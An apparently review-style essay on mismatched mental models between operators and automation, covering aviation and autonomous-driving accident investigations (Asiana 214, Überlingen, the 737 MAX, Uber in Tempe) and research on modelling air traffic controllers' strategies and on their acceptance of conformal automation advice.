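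People and AI agents that work together over days or weeks often share files that record goals, plans and decisions. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a record is not enough, because its meaning can change while its contents stay the same. An air traffic record might show that AEU666 is on a certain heading, but not that the controller chose it to avoid a storm. Once the storm has moved, a colleague or a computer that reads the record may keep the aircraft on a detour it no longer needs.

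Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which people and agents build a shared understanding, act on it, diverge in their understanding as the work changes, and have to rebuild it. They recommend helping people and agents see which parts of a record still apply, and rebuilding the understanding when a mismatch would have serious consequences. They based the framework on two studies of research teams and their own experience of working with agents, but have not yet tested it. The settings were office and scientific work, where people usually have time to stop and ask.

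Other recent work they summarise gives some reason to think the problem is real. A 2026 study found that giving agents files of background information made them more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful. In a 2024 study, language models produced fewer of the small checks and acknowledgements people use to confirm they have understood each other. Cooke's theory would predict trouble in both cases, because the agents had information or fluent language but lacked the interaction that makes it useful.

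#### Measuring sharing with a machine

Andrews and colleagues noted in 2022 that an AI system could not easily complete a questionnaire or take part in an interview. Today's language models can do both, but a model's description of its plans may not match what it does. A prediction test partly avoids this problem. Researchers could ask the controller to predict what the tool will propose, use the tool to predict what the controller will do, and compare both predictions with what happens.

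Teams may also be able to detect a mismatch without asking anyone. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 system that used team members' actions in simulated healthcare scenarios to infer when their mental models had diverged. The system needed a specified model of the task and of how each member would behave. Air traffic controllers would be difficult to monitor this way, because two controllers can understand the traffic equally well and still turn different aircraft.

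## What do accidents show about mismatched mental models?

The studies of shared mental models mostly measured how well teams performed, not whether anyone got hurt. Accident investigators start from a known failure and use recordings, data and interviews to work out what the machine was doing and what people thought it was doing. In some of the best-documented accidents, operators misunderstood the machine, while in others the designers were wrong about how operators would behave.

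### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather, sank too low and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how the crew let the aircraft get too high a few miles out. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

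The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed. Pulling the levers back put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's actions for the NTSB, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014) that all three pilots in the cockpit had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the approach speed of 137 knots. The 777 has a feature that engages the autothrottle when the speed falls too low, but it does not work in HOLD. The engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds, while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109.

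The pilots had several ways to discover their mistake. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each of them, the airspeed was dropping, and lights beside the runway showed that they were too low. Nobody pushed the levers forward until 28 seconds after the speed first fell below 137 knots, which Cox thinks was ample time. But all three pilots' mental models gave them the same wrong expectation, so none of them was likely to correct the others.

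Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and the training slides left it out. In the simulator, pilots saw the feature work but not the circumstances in which it doesn't. Many other 777 pilots the investigators interviewed did not know about the exception either. One Asiana instructor had run into it several times and taught his students about it, including the pilot flying that day, but being told once was evidently not enough. The airline also encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB thought that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

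Even a well-informed pilot might have struggled to predict how this system would behave. The crew switched off each of their two flight directors, which display steering guidance, but never had both off at the same time. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, having both off together would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed. Boeing's manuals did not mention this effect.

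In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, the NTSB asked for better training on the autothrottle, a review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and low-speed alerts suited to each phase of flight. Boeing wrote new software with more low-speed protection, but FlightGlobal reports that it introduced another fault. When a pilot pushed the levers forward to abandon a landing, the autothrottle pulled them back to idle instead of disengaging as it should have. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem with updates to AI systems.

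The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) required airlines to install a corrected version within 36 months, by a deadline in 2027. The earlier version had been optional, so the extra low-speed protection became mandatory in the United States nearly eleven years after the crash.

### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, advises them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that they advise one crew to climb and the other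 to descend.

The table follows the last 50 seconds, as the German accident investigator reconstructed them in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev starts down |
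| 34 | The Boeing's pilot begins to follow his advisory |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, when it is on the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster; it keeps descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

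The Tupolev's crew had been watching the other aircraft on their display. When the controller told them to descend, they assumed he had seen the conflict and chosen a solution. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out twice that TCAS was advising them to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The BFU found that the crew overlooked how TCAS works when they decided to descend, since an advisory to climb meant that the other crew had very probably been advised to descend.

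The controller believed he had solved the problem and turned to a delayed Airbus at the next workstation. He couldn't see TCAS advisories on his screen. The BFU concluded that his instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Presumably both aircraft would also have been safe if both crews had followed TCAS, but one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS, so the aircraft collided.

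Several safeguards could have exposed the conflict earlier. A visual alert on the controller's radar would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, but maintenance work had disabled it and he did not know. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert just over two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but the telephone system there was not working. The Zurich controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which managers had allowed on quiet nights for years.

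The Tupolev's manual did give the pilots a rule for such a disagreement. It prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "back-up". The BFU judged the international rules, and the national and company rules based on them, incomplete and partly contradictory. A crew with a few seconds to decide could not have reconciled these rules.

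The danger of controllers contradicting TCAS advisories was known before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) puts the number of people on board at 677 and the distance between the aircraft at 35 feet. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the Überlingen collision happened, describes another case in which a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory.

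### Settling authority in advance

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller says, and this is now the rule. The British version, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. *ACAS*, a guidance document for controllers, forbids them to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "Clear of Conflict".

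The rule transfers authority from the controller to TCAS in the last seconds before a possible collision, so nobody has to work out which is more likely to be right. TCAS coordinates both aircraft, has more accurate altitude data than the controller's radar, and reassesses the danger every second. The controller's instruction may sometimes have been better, but accepting those cases seems reasonable because the rule has both crews follow the same authority.

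Eurocontrol (2007) describes an encounter in which this worked. The pilots of both aircraft followed their advisories and reported them, and the controller gave no further instruction. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally.

But pilots often fail to follow the advisories correctly. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58%, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Responses were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third were still incorrect. FlightGlobal reports that for advisories to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 30% and opposite reactions reached 22%.

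About half of the pilots did not reach the required rate of climb or descent, which could reflect hesitation or lack of practice as easily as disagreement with the rule. Radar records an aircraft's path but not its crew's intentions, so these figures do not show that most pilots reject the rule. Eurocontrol also acknowledged that the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether the errors made flying less safe.

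Even with a rule about authority, pilots must carry out a rare manoeuvre within seconds. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS in a classroom but never practised with it in a simulator, because their simulators did not have it. Airbus now offers one function that helps crews fly the advisory and another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. The rule also depends on working equipment. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that a number of aircraft fly in core European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings.

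### The 737 MAX: a function that pilots did not know about

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A little over four months later, another Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, an automated function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle properly when the nose was too high, as it might be shortly before a stall.

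On the Lion Air flight, MCAS responded to a danger that did not exist. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports the Indonesian investigators' finding that the system relied on a single sensor, which gave erroneous readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The crew could not have worked this out from their training because, according to The Independent's summary of the same investigation, Boeing had installed MCAS without telling pilots that it existed. Unlike the Asiana pilots, who had a wrong model of the autothrottle, the Lion Air pilots had no model of MCAS.

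The aircraft had a second sensor of the same kind, and comparing the two would have exposed the fault. The pilots might also have recognised what was happening if someone had described MCAS to them.

Boeing had a mistaken model of the pilots. Its safety assessment assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it, but the NTSB found that the pilots in the two accidents did not respond that way. Claims Journal (2019) explains one reason. In certification tests, pilots had to recover when MCAS began to lower the nose, but without the other emergencies that might accompany it. The regulations allowed this. In a real failure, a bad sensor can set off several alarms at once, and the NTSB's Dana Schulze said that years of research show how these can overwhelm pilots.

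Secrecy explains the first crash better than the second. Fortune (2018) reported in November 2018 that Boeing had sent airlines two updates since the Lion Air crash, with reminders that emergency procedures for such situations already existed. The Ethiopian crash came more than three months later. Telling pilots about a hidden function is necessary, but it may not be enough if they have to diagnose its failure close to the ground, amid several alarms.

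Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including one that manufacturers consider the effect of multiple alarms when they predict how pilots will respond. Before the aircraft began returning to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how far it could move the stabiliser. Pilots also had to train on the system.

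### Tempe: a driver as the last barrier

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was then about 110 metres away. The system tracked her until the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

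By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency and relied on the driver to intervene. It had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

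The NTSB ruled out the driver's knowledge of the system as a factor. The more important mismatch was between what Uber expected of a person watching a mostly reliable machine and what people in that position tend to do. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the accident, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one. A camera inside the car filmed the driver, so Uber could check whether its drivers were watching the road, but the NTSB found its oversight of them ineffective.

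The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Yet it described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". If such lapses are typical, Uber should have planned for them, because a single driver who must never lose attention is not a reliable last safeguard.

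Uber later made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own system was driving. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is Uber's own estimate, made after its engineers had studied the crash.

### Minab: an unresolved case

Investigators have published no comparable account of the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software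 was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether operators trusted a bad recommendation or were working from the same outdated information as the software.

### The limits of accident evidence

Anyone who knows how the Asiana flight ended can see that the green word HOLD was important, but to the pilots it was one indication among many during an approach that was already going badly. Hindsight also affects judgements about what people could have done. Cox's view that 28 seconds was ample time may well be right, but it concerns a landing that never happened, and he formed it knowing what the crew had missed.

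The evidence about what operators believed is also uneven. The Asiana pilots survived and could describe what they had expected, although none of them remembered where the thrust levers had been. Both crews at Überlingen died, so the BFU had to infer their beliefs from cockpit recordings. Each accident also had other causes, so no report can show how much of the risk came from the mismatch alone. The Asiana crew were tired, and the Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on poor maintenance as well as Boeing's design.

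Investigators also study a very unusual sample of flights. The Asiana instructor who knew about the HOLD exception had encountered it several times on approaches that evidently did not end in a crash. Other crews may have had the same wrong model for years and landed safely. Without knowing how many, investigators cannot say how much more likely a crash becomes when pilots misunderstand the autothrottle.

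No one counts the times operators recovered from failures of the automation. Before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another Lion Air crew had coped with similar symptoms, and a former airline pilot quoted by Fortune wanted to know why one crew succeeded and the other did not. The answer could be as useful to designers as the cause of the crash, but flights that land safely seldom get the same scrutiny. Counting only crashes makes operators look worse than they are because it omits the failures they caught. Eurocontrol's radar study partly avoids this bias by including advisories that pilots followed as well as those they did not, but it cannot show what the pilots believed.

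## How can an expert's strategy be turned into a model?

Boeing and Uber both misjudged how the people using their systems would behave. Designers might predict operators better with a model of what operators do, which for skilled operators means a model of expert strategy. The model would have to describe how a controller handles converging aircraft in general, because a single turn for AEU666 could fit many strategies.

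### What the model contains

*A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) describes a strategy for resolving a conflict as five choices: which aircraft to turn, when, in which direction, how far off its route, and where it should rejoin. These choices are the results of the controller's thinking, and a fuller model also includes what she looks at, how she chooses and what would make her change her method. The table gives one possible version for the two converging aircraft.

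| Element | Possible content for BAW123 and AEU666 |
|---|---|
| Cues | Which aircraft will reach the crossing point first, the angle between their paths, and BAW123's need to climb |
| Options | Turn either aircraft, or keep BAW123 below AEU666 until they have passed |
| Rule for choosing | Turn the aircraft that will arrive second, so that it passes behind the other |
| Timing | Start about seven minutes before the aircraft would come too close |
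| Safety margin | Keep them 8 nautical miles apart, although the minimum is 5 |
| Conditions for changing method | In heavy traffic, delay the climb and leave both aircraft on course |

Controllers can differ on most of these elements and still keep aircraft safely apart. Guleria and colleagues had two controllers resolve the same simulated conflicts in a Singapore sector, using only turns. After removing incomplete recordings, they had 612 solutions from one controller and 571 from the other.

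| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the aircraft farther from the crossing point | 71% of conflicts | 43% of conflicts |
| Usual direction | Behind the other aircraft | Sometimes behind it, sometimes away from both paths |
| Average start, before the aircraft would come too close | 6.6 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average greatest distance off route | 11.0 nautical miles | 16.1 nautical miles |
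| Average separation | 8.5 nautical miles | 8.8 nautical miles |

Controller B acted earlier than A and sent aircraft farther off their routes, but both left almost the same margin. An advisory timed for A might therefore reach B after she had already dealt with the conflict. Two people are too few to show how much controllers differ in general.

The last element, the conditions for changing method, is easy to leave out. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-load*, argued that some ways of doing a task take less effort than others. As traffic grows, a controller uses these easier methods more and relaxes some of her own standards, which protects her from sudden overload. With three arriving aircraft, she might work out a direct path for each, but with ten she might put them all on a standard route at the same speed.

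A model fitted to her work in light traffic would miss this change and keep proposing individual paths after she had stopped using them. Its advice would suit her least when her workload was highest. *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Loft, Sanderson and colleagues, 2007) includes the same process in a model for predicting workload, because a controller's workload depends on how she chooses to handle the traffic as well as on the amount of traffic.

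### Asking the experts

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide as they work. Experts often find it hard to state their rules in the abstract, so analysts usually ask about particular cases and also watch the experts work. *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers* (1998) describes one such procedure, which combines an interview about how controllers process information with several kinds of observation. Analysts later used the procedure in five European control centres.

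In the critical decision method, which the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, an interviewer goes through a difficult incident several times.

1. The controller chooses a hard case that she handled herself and tells the story from beginning to end.
2. She and the interviewer arrange the events on a timeline and mark the points at which she could have acted differently.
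3. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen, what she wanted to achieve and what else she considered.
4. The interviewer then changes the facts, asking what she would have done with more traffic, for example, or what a trainee would have missed.

The third step supplies the cues and options for a strategy model, and the fourth can reveal when she would change her method.

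Klein developed the theory of recognition-primed decisions from interviews with fire commanders. The commanders said they seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, which brought to mind what to watch for, what to expect and a typical response. If they had any doubt, they imagined carrying out the response. They went ahead if it seemed to work, and otherwise adjusted it or thought of another.

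A controller deciding in this way would see a climbing aircraft blocked by crossing traffic and immediately think of turning AEU666 behind BAW123. If she then imagined AEU666 meeting a third aircraft, she might turn it less sharply. A program that scores every possible turn and picks the best could often reach the same answer, but it would not describe well how she reached it. It would also probably choose differently when several turns are good enough, because she stops at the first one that works. The theory relies heavily on people's memories of their own decisions, and they may forget options they considered only briefly.

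Strategies analysis starts from the task instead of the person. It is one phase of cognitive work analysis, a framework that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed for designing systems around the demands of the work. Earlier phases establish what the system is for and which tasks somebody has to do. In the strategies phase, analysts map the ways to get from the same starting information to the same result, what each demands in time, memory and knowledge, and what makes people switch between them. The map can include strategies that nobody uses yet, some of which a machine could carry out.

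In a 1974 study, Rasmussen found that electronics technicians preferred a long series of quick, simple checks to a few that needed careful reasoning. This put less strain on their memory, though an engineer who counted only the checks would have called it inefficient. Sperandio's controllers reduced their effort in a similar way.

Some expertise is hard to draw out in any kind of interview. *Thinking Ahead* (Rogers, 1998) describes Rasmussen's "decision ladder", which runs from observation up through analysis and back down through planning to a response. In familiar situations, skilled people take a shortcut near the bottom and respond almost without thinking. They may be able to say little about such a response, but a recording would capture it.

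### Imitating recorded decisions

In imitation learning, a program receives many examples of situations paired with what a person did in them, and learns to predict the person's action in new situations. In *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020) built a separate model for each of 12 people. All were university staff or students, and none had more training than a five-day course.

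Each participant controlled simulated traffic for 80 minutes, in four runs. Whenever someone gave a command, the simulator saved it along with a diagram of the speeds and headings that would keep that aircraft clear of the others. The researchers trained neural networks on the first three runs to predict the command from the diagram, then tested them on the fourth.

The researchers scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for prediction no better than chance. Unlike simple accuracy, it does not reward always predicting the most common command. The average score was 0.76 for the direction of the command (left or right, faster or slower), 0.64 for its size and 0.52 for its type (a change of heading, a change of speed or an instruction to fly directly to a point).

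The personal networks scored 0.08 higher on average than general ones trained on equally large samples of everyone's commands. The gain reached 0.20 for one participant, but for two others the personal network scored no better or worse. People who behaved more consistently were easier to predict. These results suggest that individual strategies exist and that a program can learn part of them from little more than an hour of work, but they don't show that the same would be true of professionals.

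The networks also leave out two important parts of a strategy. The first is the choice of which aircraft to command and when, because each network starts after the participant has made that choice. The second is planning several steps ahead, because each network represents a single moment. Some participants deliberately pointed an aircraft towards a distant conflict while they resolved a closer one, intending to turn it again later.

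Guleria and colleagues tried to predict the whole manoeuvre. They trained five models for each of their two controllers and linked them in a chain, so that the predicted choice of aircraft helped predict the timing, and so on up to the point where the aircraft rejoined its route. The models correctly predicted which aircraft the controller chose in 95% of conflicts for controller A and 94% for controller B. Always guessing each controller's more frequent choice would have been right in 71% and 57% of conflicts, respectively. On average, the predicted starting point of the turn was off by about half a nautical mile or less, and the predicted heading by about four or five degrees.

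Those figures probably overstate how well a working tool would perform. The inputs listed in the paper include the initial heading of the aircraft that the controller turned and its distance from the crossing point when the turn began. A tool could not know either before the controller acted. The tests also used the same five crossing points as the training, so they give little evidence of performance on unfamiliar traffic.

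The earlier paper *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018) reports that programs could identify strategies that operators had demonstrated and apply them to new but similar conflicts without another demonstration. According to Guleria and colleagues, these were conflicts between two aircraft at three fixed angles, and the operator could turn only one of the two.

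### Inferring what the expert wants

Instead of copying actions, a program can try to work out which objective would make them the best choice. Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, applied this idea to three days of arrivals at Seattle-Tacoma airport. Their planner looks for the path with the lowest cost, where

cost of a path = sum over its segments of length × (1 + penalty).

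Suppose the direct path is 100 kilometres long and 20 kilometres of it cross an area with a penalty of 0.5. The path then counts as 80 + 20 × 1.5 = 110 kilometres, so the planner would choose a 105-kilometre detour that avoids the area. The inverse method estimates the penalty from the routes controllers choose. If they keep sending aircraft on that detour, and nothing else explains it, the area's penalty must be more than 0.25.

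The program learns the penalties by repeating three steps.

1. It plans the cheapest path between the same start and end points as a real flight, using its current penalties.
2. It compares this path with the one that the aircraft really flew.
3. It raises the penalties where only the planned path went and lowers them where the real aircraft flew.

The method assumes that controllers are much more likely to choose a path with a lower cost, but not that they always choose perfectly. The program also learns from the data a separate penalty for flying too close to other aircraft.

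After training, the planned paths closely followed the real ones, apart from small oscillations in altitude. People can view the penalties as a map and compare them with the airport's published arrival routes. Because the objective is separate from the planner, designers can switch to a different kind of aircraft without relearning the penalties. Tolstaya and colleagues note that directly copied behaviour may transfer poorly to new situations.

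The planner assumed a constant speed, though, and was too coarse for the last stage of a landing. It also learned from traffic that many controllers had handled on routes set by the airport, so the penalties reflect how Seattle's airspace operated on those days more than how any one controller thinks. Different objectives can explain the same behaviour. A controller might avoid an area because of noise rules, a neighbouring sector or an old habit, and the penalty would look the same in each case.

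### Habit, skill and rare events

Interviews need only a few well-chosen cases from each expert, but they take analysts a lot of time. Learning from behaviour takes hundreds of examples per person. Radar archives hold far more examples, but Guleria and colleagues point out that they seldom show what a conflict looked like before somebody resolved it, and that it is hard to tell which controller was responsible. Researchers therefore have to create conflicts in simulators, as both teams that modelled individuals did.

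Interview results are also easier to read. A controller can read a written rule and say that it is wrong, but can do much less with the weights of a neural network, though van Rooijen and colleagues hoped that using a diagram as input would make their network easier to follow. The penalty map is in between, since it shows what controllers avoided but not why.

Interviews are also better than recordings for studying rare events. Interviewers using the critical decision method ask about unusual incidents, while a few days of recordings may contain none. A planner could in principle use an inferred objective in a situation that nobody has recorded, but only if the objective includes whatever matters there. For example, penalties learned from three days of good weather would not account for storms.

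Neither approach reliably separates skill from habit. In one part of the Singapore sector, controller B always sent aircraft back to their route at the same point, although another point was often available. This may have been a skilled way of keeping the traffic orderly, as Guleria and colleagues suggest, or just a habit. The models predicted B's choice 99% of the time, but that accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. An interviewer could at least ask B for the reason, although people can invent good reasons for their habits.

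Professional experience does not solve this problem. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) analysed how airline crews handled combinations of failures in a full-flight simulator. In one experiment, 12 crews abandoned a landing in strong wind, lost the autopilot's heading control and then hit birds, which stopped one engine and damaged two more. Industry experts listed the actions they wanted to see, and the researchers separately classified how each crew made its decisions.

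The detailed analysis covers nine crews that the experts had scored relatively high or low. When managing the engines, the three crews that worked mainly from plans, experience or predictions carried out 57% to 71% of the desired actions. The other six, which acted mostly from habit, by association or almost at random, carried out 14% to 57%. Leaving out the crews with middling scores probably sharpened the contrast.

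In the other experiment, lightning struck the aircraft after take-off from Amsterdam, while bad weather was approaching the airport. The researchers found four patterns in how crews decided where to land. In the two better patterns, which differed mainly in how crews combined planning with immediate tasks, crews gathered information early about what lay further ahead. Some of the lower-scoring crews stayed focused on immediate problems, such as the engines and nearby weather, and considered where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam. Others decided quickly, with little information and without considering alternatives. The higher-scoring crews all diverted to Brussels, but this result is partly circular because avoiding Amsterdam was one of the six actions that earned points.

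These results conflict less than they seem to with Klein's theory, in which experts do well by acting on recognition. His commanders checked a doubtful response by imagining its consequences, and the weaker crews often skipped that kind of check. Recognition is also less useful when several failures combine in a way nobody has met before. Every crew was qualified, so a program that learned from all qualified crews would have copied the poor strategies along with the good ones. Designers need an independent way to judge which behaviour is worth copying.

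### Building strategies into a planning agent

Engineers can also write controllers' strategies into a program by hand. *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) describes an algorithm by Heinz Erzberger that uses controllers' knowledge to generate solutions and tests them until one works. But the paper argues that learning from data could find more efficient rules than the controllers' own. That argument is good if the program will do the controlling, but weaker if a controller has to understand and accept its proposals.

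*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllers expect solutions to use standard traffic flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, with instructions they can give by radio in ordinary phrases. Mathematical optimisation often produces paths that are safe but look erratic, and it is very hard to express the controllers' preferences as a cost function.

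Agent Mallard is a program from Project Bluebird, a British research project on AI for air traffic control. It sorts each conflict between two aircraft into one of 36 classes, based on their vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. Each class has a ranked list of strategies. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the preferred strategy is to move both to their own left, or both to their own right, onto parallel lanes 7 nautical miles apart. Each aircraft should stay within 1 nautical mile of its lane, so at least 5 nautical miles remain between them. Lower-ranked strategies include having one aircraft descend or climb.

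Before adopting a strategy, Mallard simulates the whole sector up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and pilots' response times. It also checks that the aircraft would stay apart for 15 minutes if radio contact failed. If the change creates a new conflict, the program tries to resolve it, making up to three changes in a row before it goes back and tries another strategy. It accepts the first complete plan that is safe, much as Klein's commanders accepted the first response that seemed to work. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

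Instructions are timed by events instead of the clock. An instruction to rejoin a route might come only after the aircraft have passed each other, so the plan still works if the wind delays one of them. Controllers can trace every instruction to a type of conflict and a named strategy.

Mallard includes most of the elements of a strategy model, but its rankings depend on the type of conflict and not on how busy the controller is, so it lacks the kind of adjustment Sperandio described. It also needs airspace with fixed lanes, cannot generate manoeuvres outside its library and may not work for dense clusters of aircraft. British controllers and instructors who reviewed example scenarios found that its logic broadly matched their own reasoning, and they suggested changes to the rankings. Kent and colleagues give no figures for this agreement, and producing a plan that controllers recognise as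 reasonable is a much easier test than predicting what a controller would have done.

They propose to extend the library by showing controllers Mallard's solutions and asking them to accept each one or say what they would do instead. This would combine interviews with recorded decisions and could show why controllers disagree. If they differ mainly because of local conditions, such as the needs of neighbouring sectors, each sector could have its own ranking. If they still differ when the traffic and the sector are the same, as the two Singapore controllers did, a shared ranking will suit some of them better than others.

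## Does automation work better when it follows the operator's own strategy?

Controllers such as the two in Singapore resolve the same conflicts differently, and a tool could try to adapt to each of them. Strategic conformance is the apparent match between how a machine solves a problem and how the operator would solve it. The match is only apparent because a controller sees the advice but has to guess the reasons for it. A computer might turn AEU666 behind BAW123 to save fuel, while a controller would make the same turn so that she could stop watching the pair.

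The idea was a response to the failure of several earlier tools for resolving conflicts, which Westin attributes to controllers' reluctance to use them. Algorithms typically minimise detours or fuel, while controllers seem to look for robust solutions that take little effort. Eurocontrol's CORA project tried to build a tool around controllers' own rules of thumb, but the advice from such a tool may not match what a particular controller would have done.

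### Controllers' own solutions as machine advice

In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) reported an experiment with 16 professional controllers, conducted as part of a European project called MUFASA. According to Westin's thesis, the researchers avoided CORA's problem by recording each controller's solutions and replaying them, disguised as a machine's advice, instead of building a tool that imitated controllers.

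1. In the first week, the controllers worked by hand through two-minute scenarios, each with one planned conflict. Four basic scenarios appeared four times each, rotated and with new names for the exit points, so that nobody would notice the repetition.
2. During the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories.
3. In the last week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios with what they took to be an automated tool. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory.

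Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the disguised replays of their own solutions. They accepted 75.0% of these replays and 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions. They also responded faster to their own solutions (4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9) and gave them higher agreement ratings.

Traffic level affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin first suggests that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice, but later in the thesis argues that they did, and that controllers in light traffic had time to try alternatives. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right because all the advice was workable.

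The gap between the two kinds of advice may also partly reflect the quality of the solutions. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of each conflict favoured some solutions over others. If most controllers found a better solution by hand, replays of their own work would have contained it more often than the contrasting advice did. To isolate the effect of personal fit, researchers would have to give the same advisory to controllers who had chosen that solution themselves and to controllers who had not, then compare their responses.

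### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections out of 256, or 23.8%. Westin's thesis reports 64, or 25%, which agrees with its other totals. The follow-up project examined three possible reasons. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against advice from a machine (or from anyone), or the display might not have helped them understand the advice.

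Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, report results for 14 Swedish participants, five experienced controllers and nine trainees. Each participant first solved the same disguised conflict four times by hand. The two aircraft's paths crossed at a right angle, so no solution was obviously best.

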